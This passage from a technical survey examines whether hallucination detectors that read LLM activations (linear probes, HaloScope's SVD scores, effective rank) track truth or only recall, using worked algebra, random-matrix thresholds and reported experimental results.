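| Attention to subject | 92% | 58% |
| Last-token activation | 93% | 69% |
| Answer probability | 86% | 49% |
| Subject popularity | 87% | 48% |

The last-token probe scored 92% on Mistral's unassociated errors and 63% on its associated ones. Sampling five answers and checking their consistency had the same weakness, scoring 84% on LLaMA's unassociated errors and 62% on its associated ones. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago will tend to repeat the mistake across samples.

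The geometry of LLaMA's activations shows the same pattern. The silhouette coefficient compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group, and is near 1 when the groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. For last-token activations, it was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, but 0.002 between correct answers and associated ones.

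One measurement applies SVD to the model's weights, as HARP does, but in an early feed-forward layer. If V holds the leading singular vectors of the weight matrix and x is the layer's input at a subject token, the share of x that lies in their subspace is

r(x) = |Vᵀx|² / |x|²

For example, if x is (3, 4) and V contains only the first axis, r is 9/25, or 36%. This share was clearly lower for unassociated hallucinations than for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues infer that the model learned the subjects of its associated errors well in training, but not the subjects of its unassociated errors. If so, the subspace would reflect how well the model learned about a person, whether or not its answer about that person is right.

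They also trained LLaMA to refuse questions that it had answered wrongly. After training on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, along with 1,000 correct answers to keep, the model refused 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind. But it refused only 28% of the associated kind, and 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. So the training taught it to recognise unfamiliar subjects, but not to tell associated errors from correct answers. When trained on associated hallucinations, the model still refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

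The first version of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) concluded that models do not encode truthfulness at all. The later version claims only that internal states mainly reflect recall. The weaker claim fits the results better, because the last-token probe scored 69% on associated errors (95% confidence interval 66% to 72%), well above chance.

### Are the results built into the categories?

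One objection is that the argument is circular, because Cheang and colleagues define associated hallucinations by their dependence on attention to the subject, and then find that such hallucinations depend on it, as correct answers do. They concede this, but reply that they also corrupted the activations at the subject's tokens and at the last token, neither of which they used for labelling. These interventions changed the output a lot for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and less for unassociated hallucinations.

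This reply is weaker than it looks, because information about the subject can reach later positions only through attention. If blocking that attention changes the output a lot, corrupting the information it carries will usually do so too.

Another problem is that the rule tends to sort errors into confident and unconfident ones. Hiding the subject leaves the model with only "The name of the father of … is", so it spreads its probability over many names. If it had put 90% on one name before, blocking attention changes the probabilities a lot, but if it had already spread them widely, blocking changes little. Answer probability should therefore work much better on the unconfident errors.

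Popularity is better evidence because it is measured by Wikipedia page views, which don't come from the model. An intervention inside the network sorted the errors, yet the resulting groups differ sharply in how famous their subjects are. This supports the idea that associated hallucinations come from familiar subjects, but it doesn't show that activations contain no information about truth.

Showing that would require a comparison of correct and wrong answers that depend equally on the subject, which Cheang and colleagues don't report. Every associated hallucination lies above the average divergence for correct answers, while many correct answers lie below it. The probe's 69% might therefore reflect this difference in dependence or some information about truth.

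### Varying the strength of an association

A controlled experiment avoids these labels because the researchers decide in advance what a model can learn. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was chosen at random from all possible values. At ρ = 0.9, someone who knew only the surname could guess the attribute correctly slightly more than 90% of the time.

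They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on 10,000 of these people, each described in 50 different ways. For the detection test, they took 2,000 people from the training data and made up others by changing the middle names. They asked the models for the birthplaces of both groups and counted any answer about a made-up person as a hallucination.

Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but most did badly at ρ = 0.9. The detectors included perplexity, two entropy measures, an attention score and a linear probe on hidden activations. The same decline occurred when Wang and colleagues further trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the invented biographies. A related experiment correlated the wording of a question with the attribute it asked about. Perplexity's AUROC was nearly 100% without this correlation and fell sharply as the correlation grew stronger.

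Because only ρ changes between runs, this is better causal evidence than a comparison of natural errors. However, the test requires the detectors to tell whether the model learned about a particular person, which is slightly different from telling whether its answer is true. The made-up people have no birthplaces, so an answer about them can't be false in the usual sense. If they came from the same population, a guess based on the surname would be right about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9.

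This makes the result more troubling for detectors, because even recall of individual facts becomes hard to recognise. At high ρ, the model can use the surname both for people it has seen and for people it hasn't, so both answers may come from the same computation. A direction that recorded the use of stored associations would then not separate the two groups.

Refusal training also worked less well as ρ increased. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown ones. In the one model size analyzed more closely, nearly all the lost accuracy came from refusals rather than wrong answers.

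Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified classifier. In one region of the input space, 99% of examples have the same label, +1 or −1, so the average label is 0.98 or −0.98. In the other region, labels are random and average zero. A classifier that generalises well gives an unseen example in the first region a score close to ±0.98, so a confidence threshold below 0.98 will accept it. A classifier that only memorised its training examples would make unseen examples easy to recognise but would be useless for anything else. The theorem concerns the classifier's output, so it doesn't rule out a probe that finds more information in the activations.

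To test larger models on real questions, they used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Here they couldn't control ρ, so they measured how often the question's and answer's entities occur in the same Wikipedia articles:

J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

In one example, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. J between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer is 0.0785, about eight times the 0.0099 for the correct one.

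They sorted the questions into five groups by J. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector did worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. They could test GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 only through the models' outputs, which also became more confident and consistent as J rose. These results are more realistic than the experiment with invented people, but they are weaker evidence about cause because questions with high J may differ from the others in many ways.

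### Evidence for more than recall

The simplest form of the recall view has trouble with negation. "The city of Tokyo is not in Canada" is true, but a model should associate Tokyo with Canada only weakly. A direction that recorded only the strength of that association would score true negated statements below false ones. But the general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues found points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The model must therefore combine its stored associations with the meaning of "not". The direction may record whether a statement agrees with those associations, which is closer to truth but still fails wherever the associations are wrong.

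Results on TruthfulQA are also difficult for the recall view to explain. Models have presumably seen the benchmark's popular misconceptions often in training, so many of their errors on it should be associated. Yet HaloScope and TSV both scored far above chance on it. Unless those scores come from shortcuts in the test data, the activations contain more information than the recall view allows.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied where probes get their information. They trained probes for 12 models on four question-answering data sets, then blocked attention from the key words of each question. They called an answer question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it did not. Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned more popular subjects, as one would expect if the probe relied on recall.

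For answer-anchored cases, the probe's output hardly changed when Luo and colleagues removed the question and ran only the answer through the model. The probe must therefore also get information from the answer itself. Luo and colleagues call this information a truthfulness signal, but an answer is seldom true or false without its question. For example, "Columbia" is correct as the capital of South Carolina but not of Georgia. The probe may instead have learned which kinds of answer tend to be right.

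In another test, they kept a correct answer but replaced the subject of the question with one from a different question. The probe's prediction changed much more often in question-anchored cases, so the activations reflect whether the answer fits the question, not just whether the model recognises the subject. However, a randomly chosen subject is rarely strongly associated with the answer. A harder test would keep Obama in the question and replace the correct answer, "Honolulu", with "Chicago", which is also strongly associated with him.

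Using both sources improved detection. With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 77.6%, while two specialised probes, weighted by a third that predicted the type of case, reached 81.2%. A single recall direction would therefore miss some of the information probes can use, even if neither source represents truth itself.

It also matters whether the model has stored the right answer alongside the wrong one. A model that outputs "Obama was born in Chicago" may never have learned about Honolulu, or it may have learned both and used the wrong one. Its activations can't reveal the right answer in the first case, but they might reflect a conflict between the two answers in the second. Cheang and colleagues don't separate these cases.

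*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separates whether a model knows a fact from whether it answers correctly. The researchers chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then found differently worded prompts that led it to answer wrongly. Changing the activations to encourage correct answers reduced these errors by up to 22%, compared with less than 8% for questions the model consistently got wrong. Linear probes trained to detect such errors with one kind of prompt also worked with another. At least some errors about facts the model has stored can therefore be detected from its activations.

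These errors can also be confident. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), a harmless paragraph about a school project made models get some known answers wrong. Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, 10% to 40% of the errors had certainty scores above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Detectors based on uncertainty would miss these errors, but a probe that found the conflict might catch them.

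### What a subspace could detect

Even if activations record only recall, a detector can still catch most errors. Suppose that every activation is

f = c + a·r + noise

where r is the recall direction, c is the same on average for truthful and hallucinated answers, and a is 1 if the model uses a strong association and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that all truthful answers have a = 1. If a share u of the hallucinated answers is unassociated, their average a is 1 − u, and the mean-difference direction is

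δ = (1 − u)r − r = −u·r

So δ points along the recall direction, and its length depends on the mix of errors. Someone who found δ using labeled answers would see a real separation between truthful and hallucinated ones, and could easily mistake δ for a truth direction.

The same mix determines the AUROC. If a detector has an AUROC of A on unassociated hallucinations and can only guess on associated ones, its overall score is

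AUROC = u·A + (1 − u)·50%

For LLaMA-3-8B, u is 84% over all of Cheang and colleagues' queries. With A = 93%, the overall AUROC would be 86%, even though the detector could not recognise any associated errors. For the most popular subjects, where u is 71%, the AUROC would be 80%. Scores in this range are common for the methods described so far, so a high AUROC alone can't show that a subspace records truth.

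On this view, a subspace method could flag an invented description of a bookstore that doesn't exist, or a guess about an obscure person's father, but not a common misconception, an outdated fact or a wrong answer that the model strongly associates with the subject. It would also flag lucky guesses, which are true but not based on a learned association. Flagging them is correct if a hallucination is defined as an answer without a basis, because a detector should then measure recall. If a hallucination is defined as a false answer, flagging them is a mistake, and recall is only a useful proxy for truth.

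Better directions or more labels would not remove this limit, because projection can't add information that the activation lacks. Cheang and colleagues recommend combining activations with fact-checking or retrieval. The two should complement each other, since associated errors mostly concern popular subjects, which are usually the easiest to look up.

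## When the leading singular vector separates true from false

Whether the signal in the activations reflects truth or only recall, a detector without labels can use it only if SVD places it among the leading directions. HaloScope scores an answer by its squared position along those directions. For this to work with a single direction, the leading singular vector v₁ must point roughly along the mean-difference direction δ, and hallucinated answers must lie farther from the centre along v₁ than truthful ones.

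Du and colleagues argue in their slides that v₁ points towards the hallucinations because that maximises the variance. They don't derive when this is true, so the algebra and worked figures below are not theirs.

### The variance condition

Suppose that truthful activations have average m, hallucinated ones have average m + δ, and both vary around their averages with the same within-class covariance Σ_W. If a share π of the answers is hallucinated, the overall average is m + πδ. Centring therefore moves the average truthful answer to −πδ and the average hallucinated one to (1 − π)δ. The gap between the two averages adds this much variance along δ:

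(1 − π)π²‖δ‖² + π(1 − π)²‖δ‖² = π(1 − π)‖δ‖²

The total covariance is the sum of the two parts:

Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ

With enough answers, v₁ is the unit vector v that maximises

vᵀΣ_W v + π(1 − π)(v·δ)²

The first term contains everything that varies among answers of the same class, such as topic, length and format. Only the second term depends on hallucination. In the simplest case, δ is one of the principal directions of Σ_W, with within-class variance w along it, and the largest variance in any perpendicular direction is b. Then v₁ points along δ only if

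w + π(1 − π)‖δ‖² > b

For example, let δ have length 4, let w be 1, and let a fifth of the answers be hallucinated. The variance along δ is then 1 + 0.16 × 16 = 3.56. If the answers also differ by topic along a perpendicular axis with variance 9, v₁ points along the topic axis, and an answer's position on that axis doesn't indicate whether it is hallucinated. If the topic axis has variance 2, v₁ points along δ. Because π(1 − π) is never more than 0.25, the variance along δ can't exceed 5, so v₁ points along a topic axis with variance 9 whatever the share of hallucinated answers.

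Real directions are seldom exactly perpendicular, so v₁ can be partly informative about hallucination even when it mostly follows something else. Suppose that the variance is 9 along the topic axis and 1 along the axis perpendicular to it, and that δ lies at 45 degrees to both. As before, δ has length 4 and π = 0.2. The leading direction then turns only nine degrees from the topic axis towards δ. If positions are normally distributed within each class, position along v₁ still has an AUROC of 78%, because hallucinated answers are also shifted along the topic axis. Using the squared position instead lowers the AUROC to 60%. A moderate AUROC for v₁ is therefore weak evidence that v₁ is a hallucination direction.

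### The mixing ratio

Now suppose that v₁ does point along δ. The expected squared positions of the two kinds of answer are

truthful: w + π²‖δ‖²

hallucinated: w + (1 − π)²‖δ‖²

The mean score of hallucinated answers minus that of truthful answers is (1 − 2π)‖δ‖², where π is the fraction of answers that are hallucinated. Hallucinated answers therefore score higher on average when they are a minority, the same when π = 0.5, and lower when they are a majority.

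One can also calculate how well the squared score ranks answers if positions are normally distributed. Let D be the distance between the class averages in within-class standard deviations, ‖δ‖/√w, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. A hallucinated answer at position H outranks a truthful one at position T when H − T and H + T have the same sign. These two quantities are independent if the classes have equal variance, so

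AUROC = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p = Φ(D/√2) and q = Φ((1 − 2π)D/√2)

The unsquared position along δ has an AUROC of p, so squaring lowers the AUROC more as π approaches 0.5. The table uses the example above, where D is 4, and adds a column for D = 1.5, which is close to the average that Lee and colleagues measured on supplied answers.

| Share hallucinated | Variance along δ | Expected score, truthful | Expected score, hallucinated | AUROC, D = 4 | AUROC, D = 1.5 |
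|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.76 | 1.04 | 15.44 | 99% | 73% |
| 20% | 3.56 | 1.64 | 11.24 | 95% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 4.36 | 8.84 | 2.44 | 13% | 38% |

The two conditions are easiest to meet at different mixing ratios. When hallucinations are rare, the squared score ranks answers well, but the hallucinations add little variance along δ, so v₁ is less likely to align with it. At 5% hallucinated answers, the variance along δ is only 1.76, which is below the variance of 2 along even the weaker topic axis. v₁ is most likely to align with δ when half the answers are hallucinated, but the squared score is useless at that ratio. With the weaker topic axis, the method works in this example if hallucinated answers make up more than 7% and clearly less than half of the collection.

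The last column is less encouraging. When D is 1.5, unsquared position along δ has an AUROC of 86%, but the squared score can't exceed 75% at any mixing ratio. HaloScope's final classifier can recover some of what squaring discards if the guessed labels are good enough to learn from. This calculation assumes equal variation within the two classes, and unequal variation could also help.

Du and colleagues describe π as moderately small in practice, which is plausible for a strong model answering everyday questions but less so for benchmarks that researchers choose because models find them hard. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated on 45% of TruthfulQA's questions. With D = 1.5, the squared score would then have an AUROC of 53% even if v₁ matched δ exactly. On the questions about people's relatives and birth dates that Cheang and colleagues used, LLaMA-3-8B was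 wrong 71% of the time, so the squared score would rank the answers backwards.

A better model makes fewer mistakes, so the same rule can also reverse from one model to another on the same questions. A company that calibrated the score's direction on one model would have to check it again for the next.

### How many answers SVD needs

The conditions so far concern the true covariance, but SVD uses an estimate computed from N answers. In HaloScope's TruthfulQA experiment with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, N was 512 and the activations had 4,096 dimensions. With eight times as many dimensions as answers, SVD can easily find a direction whose variance is large only by chance.

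Statisticians study this problem with the spiked covariance model, which combines one direction of extra variance θ, the spike, with noise of equal variance σ² in every direction. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, writes each observation as

x = u·v + σξ

where v is the fixed direction of the spike, ξ is normally distributed noise, and u is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a mild limit on extreme values, u can have any distribution. It can therefore take one value for truthful answers and another for hallucinated ones, which makes the two-class mixture a special case with θ = π(1 − π)‖δ‖².

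If d and N both grow while their ratio stays fixed, v₁ recovers part of the true direction only if

θ/σ² > √(d/N)

Below this threshold, v₁ ends up at right angles to the true direction. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) credits the model to Johnstone and the discovery of the transition, known as the BBP transition, to Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The threshold disappears as d/N approaches zero.

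For d = 4,096 and N = 512, the threshold is √8, or about 2.8. In the worked example at π = 0.2, θ is 2.56 and σ² is 1, so SVD would miss δ even without a competing topic axis. The true variance is 3.56 along δ and 1 in every other direction. But among 512 random points in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will have a sample variance of about (1 + √8)² = 14.7 from noise alone. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) stresses that this can happen with perfectly Gaussian data, so SVD can fail without outliers or unusual distributions.

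Above the threshold, Nadler's formula gives the squared cosine of the angle between v₁ and the true direction. With r = θ/σ², it is

(r²N/d − 1) / (r²N/d + r)

The example needs more than 625 answers before v₁ contains any of δ, and progress after that is gradual:

| Answers | Squared cosine between v₁ and δ |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |

Real activations fit this model only roughly. Lee and colleagues report that the within-class covariance is far from spherical, which means activations vary much more in some directions than others. If most of the variance lies in a few hundred directions, noise has fewer directions in which to produce a false leading singular vector, and the threshold based on all 4,096 dimensions can be too strict.

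Unequal variance also makes high-variance nuisance directions easy to find. According to *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012), when the other variances are held fixed, recovery of a dominant direction depends on d/(Nλ₁), where λ₁ is the variance along that direction. If a topic axis has 1,000 times the variance of the other directions, this ratio is 0.008 for 512 answers in 4,096 dimensions, so SVD will recover the axis accurately. A small collection of answers can therefore give a very stable v₁ that is unrelated to hallucination.

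HaloScope's results also suggest that the simple threshold doesn't apply directly. With 100 unlabelled answers the threshold would be 6.4, yet the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 73%, compared with 79% for 512 answers. Either the leading directions had enough variance for SVD to find them with few answers, or the labelled validation set and the final classifier made up for a poor v₁.

Nadler also shows that finite samples have no sharp threshold, although the leading direction may still suddenly lose its relation to the true one. This happens when the largest variance due to noise exceeds the variance due to the signal, and v₁ switches from the signal direction to the noise direction. If the two variances are close, adding or removing a few answers might change v₁ completely.

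Random matrix theory can help show whether a leading direction is more than noise. It predicts the range of sample variances that pure noise would produce, given by the Marčenko–Pastur distribution. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives an example where a hidden direction with a true variance of 2.5 produces a sample variance clearly outside this range. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) applies the idea to neural networks and treats such outliers as carrying causal information when compressing a model.

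An outlier shows only that the answers differ systematically in some respect, and differences in topic can produce one as easily as differences in truth. Ettori's hallucination detector, EigenTrack, therefore summarises how the whole set of variances changes as the model writes and passes the summary to a classifier, rather than assuming that the largest outlier is the hallucination direction.

### How much variance the mean difference contributes

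δ accounted for less than 3% of the variance in Lee and colleagues' supplied answers. But the average share across 4,096 directions is only 0.02%, so δ could still be a leading direction.

The separation along δ is more informative. At D = 1.5 and π = 0.5, the difference between the classes adds 0.25 × 1.5² = 0.56 times the within-class variance along δ. That is 36% of the variance along δ and at most about 1% of the total variance. The other 64% of the variance along δ lies within the classes and would be there even if all the answers were truthful.

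A mean difference of this size therefore can't make a direction with ordinary variance the leading singular vector. It multiplies the variance along δ by at most 1.56, or by 1.36 if a fifth of the answers are hallucinated. With a fifth hallucinated, v₁ can follow δ only if the within-class variance along δ is already at least 74% of the largest variance in any other direction. If it were only a tenth of the largest variance, D would have to be 7.5, far above anything Lee and colleagues measured.

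Lee and colleagues' comparison of classifiers on TruthfulQA also suggests that δ lies partly outside the first few directions. Classifying answers by their position along δ alone gave an average AUROC of about 82%, while a classifier trained with labels on the five leading SVD directions reached 79.5%. If those five directions contained all of δ, the second classifier could have used it and should have done at least about as well. Lee and colleagues rescaled each coordinate before fitting their methods, whereas HaloScope only centres the activations. Rescaling can change which directions lead, so their variance figures may not apply to HaloScope.

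Plots of the first two principal components give mixed results. *HD-NDEs* (2025), which presents a detector based on differential equations, finds that true and false answers separate fairly clearly on TruthfulQA but overlap heavily on a set of factual statements from the True-False data. The paper attributes the difference to its TruthfulQA examples, which it selected for large differences in wording, measured by the number of single-character edits between texts. If so, the separation on TruthfulQA may partly reflect SVD detecting differences in wording.

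Aiersilan found a related problem when measuring the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. On FEVER, a fact-checking data set, this ratio was highest at block 0, the start of the network, for all three models, but true and false examples overlapped heavily in the plots of that block. Aiersilan attributes the early peak to the identity of the words rather than to truth. A layer can therefore be the wrong one to use even when the distance between its class averages, measured with labels, is large.

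### Planted features

One can test the variance condition directly by adding an irrelevant difference to the data and checking whether the leading component then separates the data by that difference. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to three methods that use contrast pairs: contrast-consistent search (CCS), its principal-component variant, and k-means, which sorts points into two clusters.

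In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews, each followed by the claim that the review was positive or negative. All three methods usually identified the correct claim. They then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. The principal-component method and k-means sorted the prompts by their last word, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed from one another only in their random starting values.

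The model still represented the sentiment of the reviews. Farquhar and colleagues' plot of the first three components shows a large division between "Banana" and "Shed" and a less prominent one by sentiment. They also report that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments. However, sentiment was no longer the leading direction, as the variance condition would predict.

Subtracting paired activations didn't remove the planted word's effect, even though both members of each pair ended with that word. The word must therefore also have changed the difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions, which can easily happen in a nonlinear network.

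The experiment is a severe test because each word appears in half the prompts, which gives π(1 − π) its maximum value of 0.25. A word that appeared in only 5% of prompts would contribute less than a fifth as much variance for the same effect size.

In a more realistic version of the experiment, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of each review. The three methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, but either explanation counts against a method that is supposed to find truth. An instruction-tuned T5 model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

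The principal-component method did better when Alice's opinion was only implied. In the prompt, she answered questions about a text's topic correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers for new company texts, whereas the principal-component method and k-means mostly gave the right ones. So a competing feature doesn't always dominate the leading component, though the first three components still separated company texts from the others.

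Farquhar and colleagues also prove that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe that outputs it minimises the CCS loss, so the loss can't single out truth even in principle. The theorem doesn't apply to HaloScope, which uses variance instead of this loss, but the experiments are relevant because they concern the same leading components. Single answers may well be harder to classify than pairs, since no subtraction removes their topic.

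Later experiments found similar problems with features that, unlike planted words, occur naturally in the data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods on LIAR, a set of political statements, where the task was to judge whether each statement was factually correct. Nearly every method's predictions agreed more with the statement's political leaning than with its correctness. Only ensembles of probes based on principal components avoided this.

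### Prompts that make truth more salient

Prompts can also increase the variance due to truth. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, tested this on the True-False data, the source of the overlapping statements in *HD-NDEs*. They gave LLaMA2-7B-Chat each statement followed by the question "Is the above statement correct?" and took the last token's activation at the final layer. True and false statements were hard to separate in the first two components without the question, but separated well with it for all six topics, including animals, cities and companies.

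Zhang and colleagues measured the share of total variance along δ. Averaged over the six topics, it was 7.3% without a prompt and between 8.8% and 15.1% with ten differently worded prompts. The best prompt asked whether the statement "accurately reflect[s] the truth". Even without a prompt, the share was more than twice the upper limit reported by Lee and colleagues, perhaps because short statements on a single topic vary less in other ways.

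The share of variance is an imperfect measure because it would also rise if the statements within each class spread out along δ, which would not make them easier to classify. The plots are better evidence that the prompt helps because they show the two groups moving apart.

The likely reason is that the last activation now comes just before the model would answer the question. At the final layer, this activation determines whether the next word is "yes" or "no", so the model's answer becomes one of the main differences between the activations for different statements. This may make true and false statements easier to separate, but it also makes the method more like asking the model directly. If the model has learned a misconception, the leading component would probably reflect it.

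Prompting doesn't solve the mixing-ratio problem. The True-False data has almost equal numbers of true and false statements, so a squared score along δ would be close to useless even after the prompt has aligned the leading singular vector with δ. Telling them apart would require the signed position along δ and a few labels to determine which end means true.

Choosing a prompt can also require labels. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs by the share of variance along δ, which can't be calculated without labels. Farquhar and colleagues compared three natural prompts on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla. The principal-component method did poorly with the plain prompt and better with the two that asked for literal answers, one of which attributed them to a careful professor. The differences were less consistent in other models. Without labels, there is no principled way to tell which prompt makes truth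 the leading direction.

### Several directions and a few labels

Using k directions relaxes the variance condition, because δ then only has to lie mostly within the k leading directions. In the worked example with a topic axis of variance 9, the δ direction has the second-largest variance, so k = 2 captures it. This helps explain why Du and colleagues found that a moderate k worked better than v₁ alone.

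But adding directions to an unlabelled score also adds their noise. HaloScope multiplies the squared position along each direction by the singular value, which is proportional to the standard deviation along that direction. In the example, up to a common factor, the topic axis adds an average of 3 × 9 = 27 to the score for both truthful and hallucinated answers. The δ axis adds an average of 1.89 × 1.64 = 3.1 for truthful answers and 1.89 × 11.24 = 21.2 for hallucinated ones. The classes therefore differ by 18 points on average, but the topic term alone has a standard deviation of 38 if topic positions are normally distributed, so differences in topic hide much of the signal that the δ axis adds.

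A few labels can remove this noise by showing which direction to use. Suppose one of the ten leading directions is δ, with D = 1.5, and the other nine are useless. On 50 truthful and 50 hallucinated answers, the useless directions will nearly always have an AUROC within about 16 points of 50%, so δ, at 86%, will stand out. The labels also show which end of δ corresponds to hallucinated answers, so squaring is no longer needed. Without squaring, the mixing ratio no longer determines the ranking.

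Picking a single direction works less well if δ is spread over many. If δ were divided equally among ten directions with the same within-class variance, each would have an AUROC of only 63%, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 labels. A probe that combines the directions could still reach 86%, but fitting it takes more labels than picking a single direction. Much of the useful information appears to be spread out this way, since Lee and colleagues' labelled probe did far better with 100 SVD directions than with five.

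Each relaxation replaces an assumption about geometry with information from labels. Using v₁ with a fixed threshold requires both conditions to hold. With 100 validation answers, HaloScope can avoid some failures by choosing another layer or a larger k, but it still uses the squared score. A supervised probe on the leading directions needs only enough of the signal within the subspace and enough labels to find it, so it can work even when the signal doesn't have the largest variance and hallucinations aren't a minority.

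### Testing the assumptions

Someone using HaloScope on a new model can test most of these assumptions before relying on its scores. The first four tests in the table need no truth labels. The others need a labelled sample of the model's own answers, separate from any answers used to choose the layer or k.

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| There are enough answers to estimate the leading directions. | Split the answers into two random halves, with all answers to a question in the same half. Run SVD on each and compare the subspaces. Nearly perpendicular subspaces suggest noise. |
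| The leading directions don't mainly follow topic, length or format. | Correlate position along each direction with answer length, question source and type of answer. |
| An irrelevant feature doesn't easily take over. | Insert one of two irrelevant opinions at random, rerun SVD and check whether position along v₁ separates them. |
| The result doesn't depend on the exact prompt. | Repeat the procedure with several equally natural prompts and compare the rankings. |
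| Truthful and hallucinated answers have different averages. | Estimate δ on some questions and measure the AUROC of position along it on others. |
| The chosen subspace contains most of δ. | Calculate Σⱼ(δ·vⱼ)²/‖δ‖² over the k directions, and compare it with the value after shuffling the labels. |
| Hallucinated answers are a clear minority. | Label a random sample. If 20 of 100 are hallucinated, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%. If 45 are, the sample can't settle which class is larger. |
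| Hallucinated answers lie farther from the centre. | Fix the direction of the score in advance and check that its AUROC is clearly above 50%. |

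## Whether hallucinated answers are more spread out

The calculations in the previous section assumed that truthful and hallucinated answers vary equally around their averages. HaloScope's squared score could also work if hallucinated answers vary more along v₁, because they would then tend to lie farther from the centre on both sides, even when the two averages coincide.

Suppose two truthful answers lie at −1 and 1 along v₁, and two hallucinated ones lie at −3 and 3. Both classes average zero, so δ is zero and a mean-difference probe cannot tell them apart. Ranking the answers by position orders two of the four truthful-hallucinated pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 50%. The squared positions are 1 for both truthful answers and 9 for both hallucinated ones, so they separate the classes perfectly.

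If positions are normally distributed, the classes overlap. Let s be the standard deviation of hallucinated answers along v₁ divided by that of truthful ones. With equal averages, the squared score has

AUROC = arctan(s) / 90°

This is 50% when s is 1, 70% when s is 2 and 80% when s is 3. The mixing ratio π doesn't appear in the formula because both averages stay at the centre whatever the share of hallucinated answers. A larger share also helps SVD find the direction, because it raises the total variance along it. If the variance is 1 for truthful answers and 9 for hallucinated ones, the total rises from 2.6 at π = 0.2 to 6.6 at π = 0.7. With a pure mean shift, by contrast, the squared score would rank answers backwards at π = 0.7.

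Small differences in spread can also add up across directions. If hallucinated answers have 1.5 times the variance of truthful ones along one direction, the squared position along it has an AUROC of only 56%. If 64 independent directions of equal variance each show this difference, the sum of the squared positions has an AUROC of about 95%. The gain would be smaller for real activations, because a few high-variance directions would dominate the sum.

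### Effective rank

The most detailed evidence that hallucinated answers vary differently comes from the paper on LOTUS, the detector that combines nine layers. It relies on effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of activations varies in. Let λⱼ be the variance along principal component j, and let pⱼ be its share of the total, λⱼ/Σλ. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank is k. In the four-answer example from the first section, v₁ and v₂ account for 90% and 10% of the variance, so the effective rank is 1.38.

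*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) credits the measure to Roy and Vetterli but calculates the shares from singular values instead of variances. In the example, the shares are then 75% and 25%, and the effective rank is 1.75. Effective ranks from papers that use different versions are therefore not comparable.

Effective rank measures how evenly variance is spread over directions. It depends only on each direction's share of the total, so doubling every variance leaves it unchanged. A squared score instead depends on how far answers lie from the centre, so hallucinated answers could have a higher effective rank and still lie closer to the centre along v₁.

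### LOTUS's spectra

Sharma and colleagues analysed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to questions from TyDiQA-GP. They calculated separate covariance matrices for correct and hallucinated answers at each layer, using only LOTUS's summary of the highest value of each coordinate. They drew equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers because estimates of effective rank tend to rise with the number of answers. In a stricter comparison, they drew one correct and one hallucinated answer from each question that had both.

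Across layers 15 to 23, the leading 64 of 3,584 directions held 64.7% to 66.4% of the variance for correct answers and 52.3% to 55.5% for hallucinated ones. The effective rank of hallucinated answers was 2.01 to 2.22 times that of correct answers when there were equal numbers of each, and 1.52 to 1.60 times with paired questions. The table gives averages over 20 draws and the AUROC of a classifier trained on labelled data that uses one layer.

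| Layer | Correct, equal numbers | Hallucinated, equal numbers | Correct, paired | Hallucinated, paired | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 47.3 | 136.6 | 35.0 | 66.5 | 76.5% |
| 15 to 23 | 97.7 | 204.7 | 59.6 | 93.4 | 86.8% |
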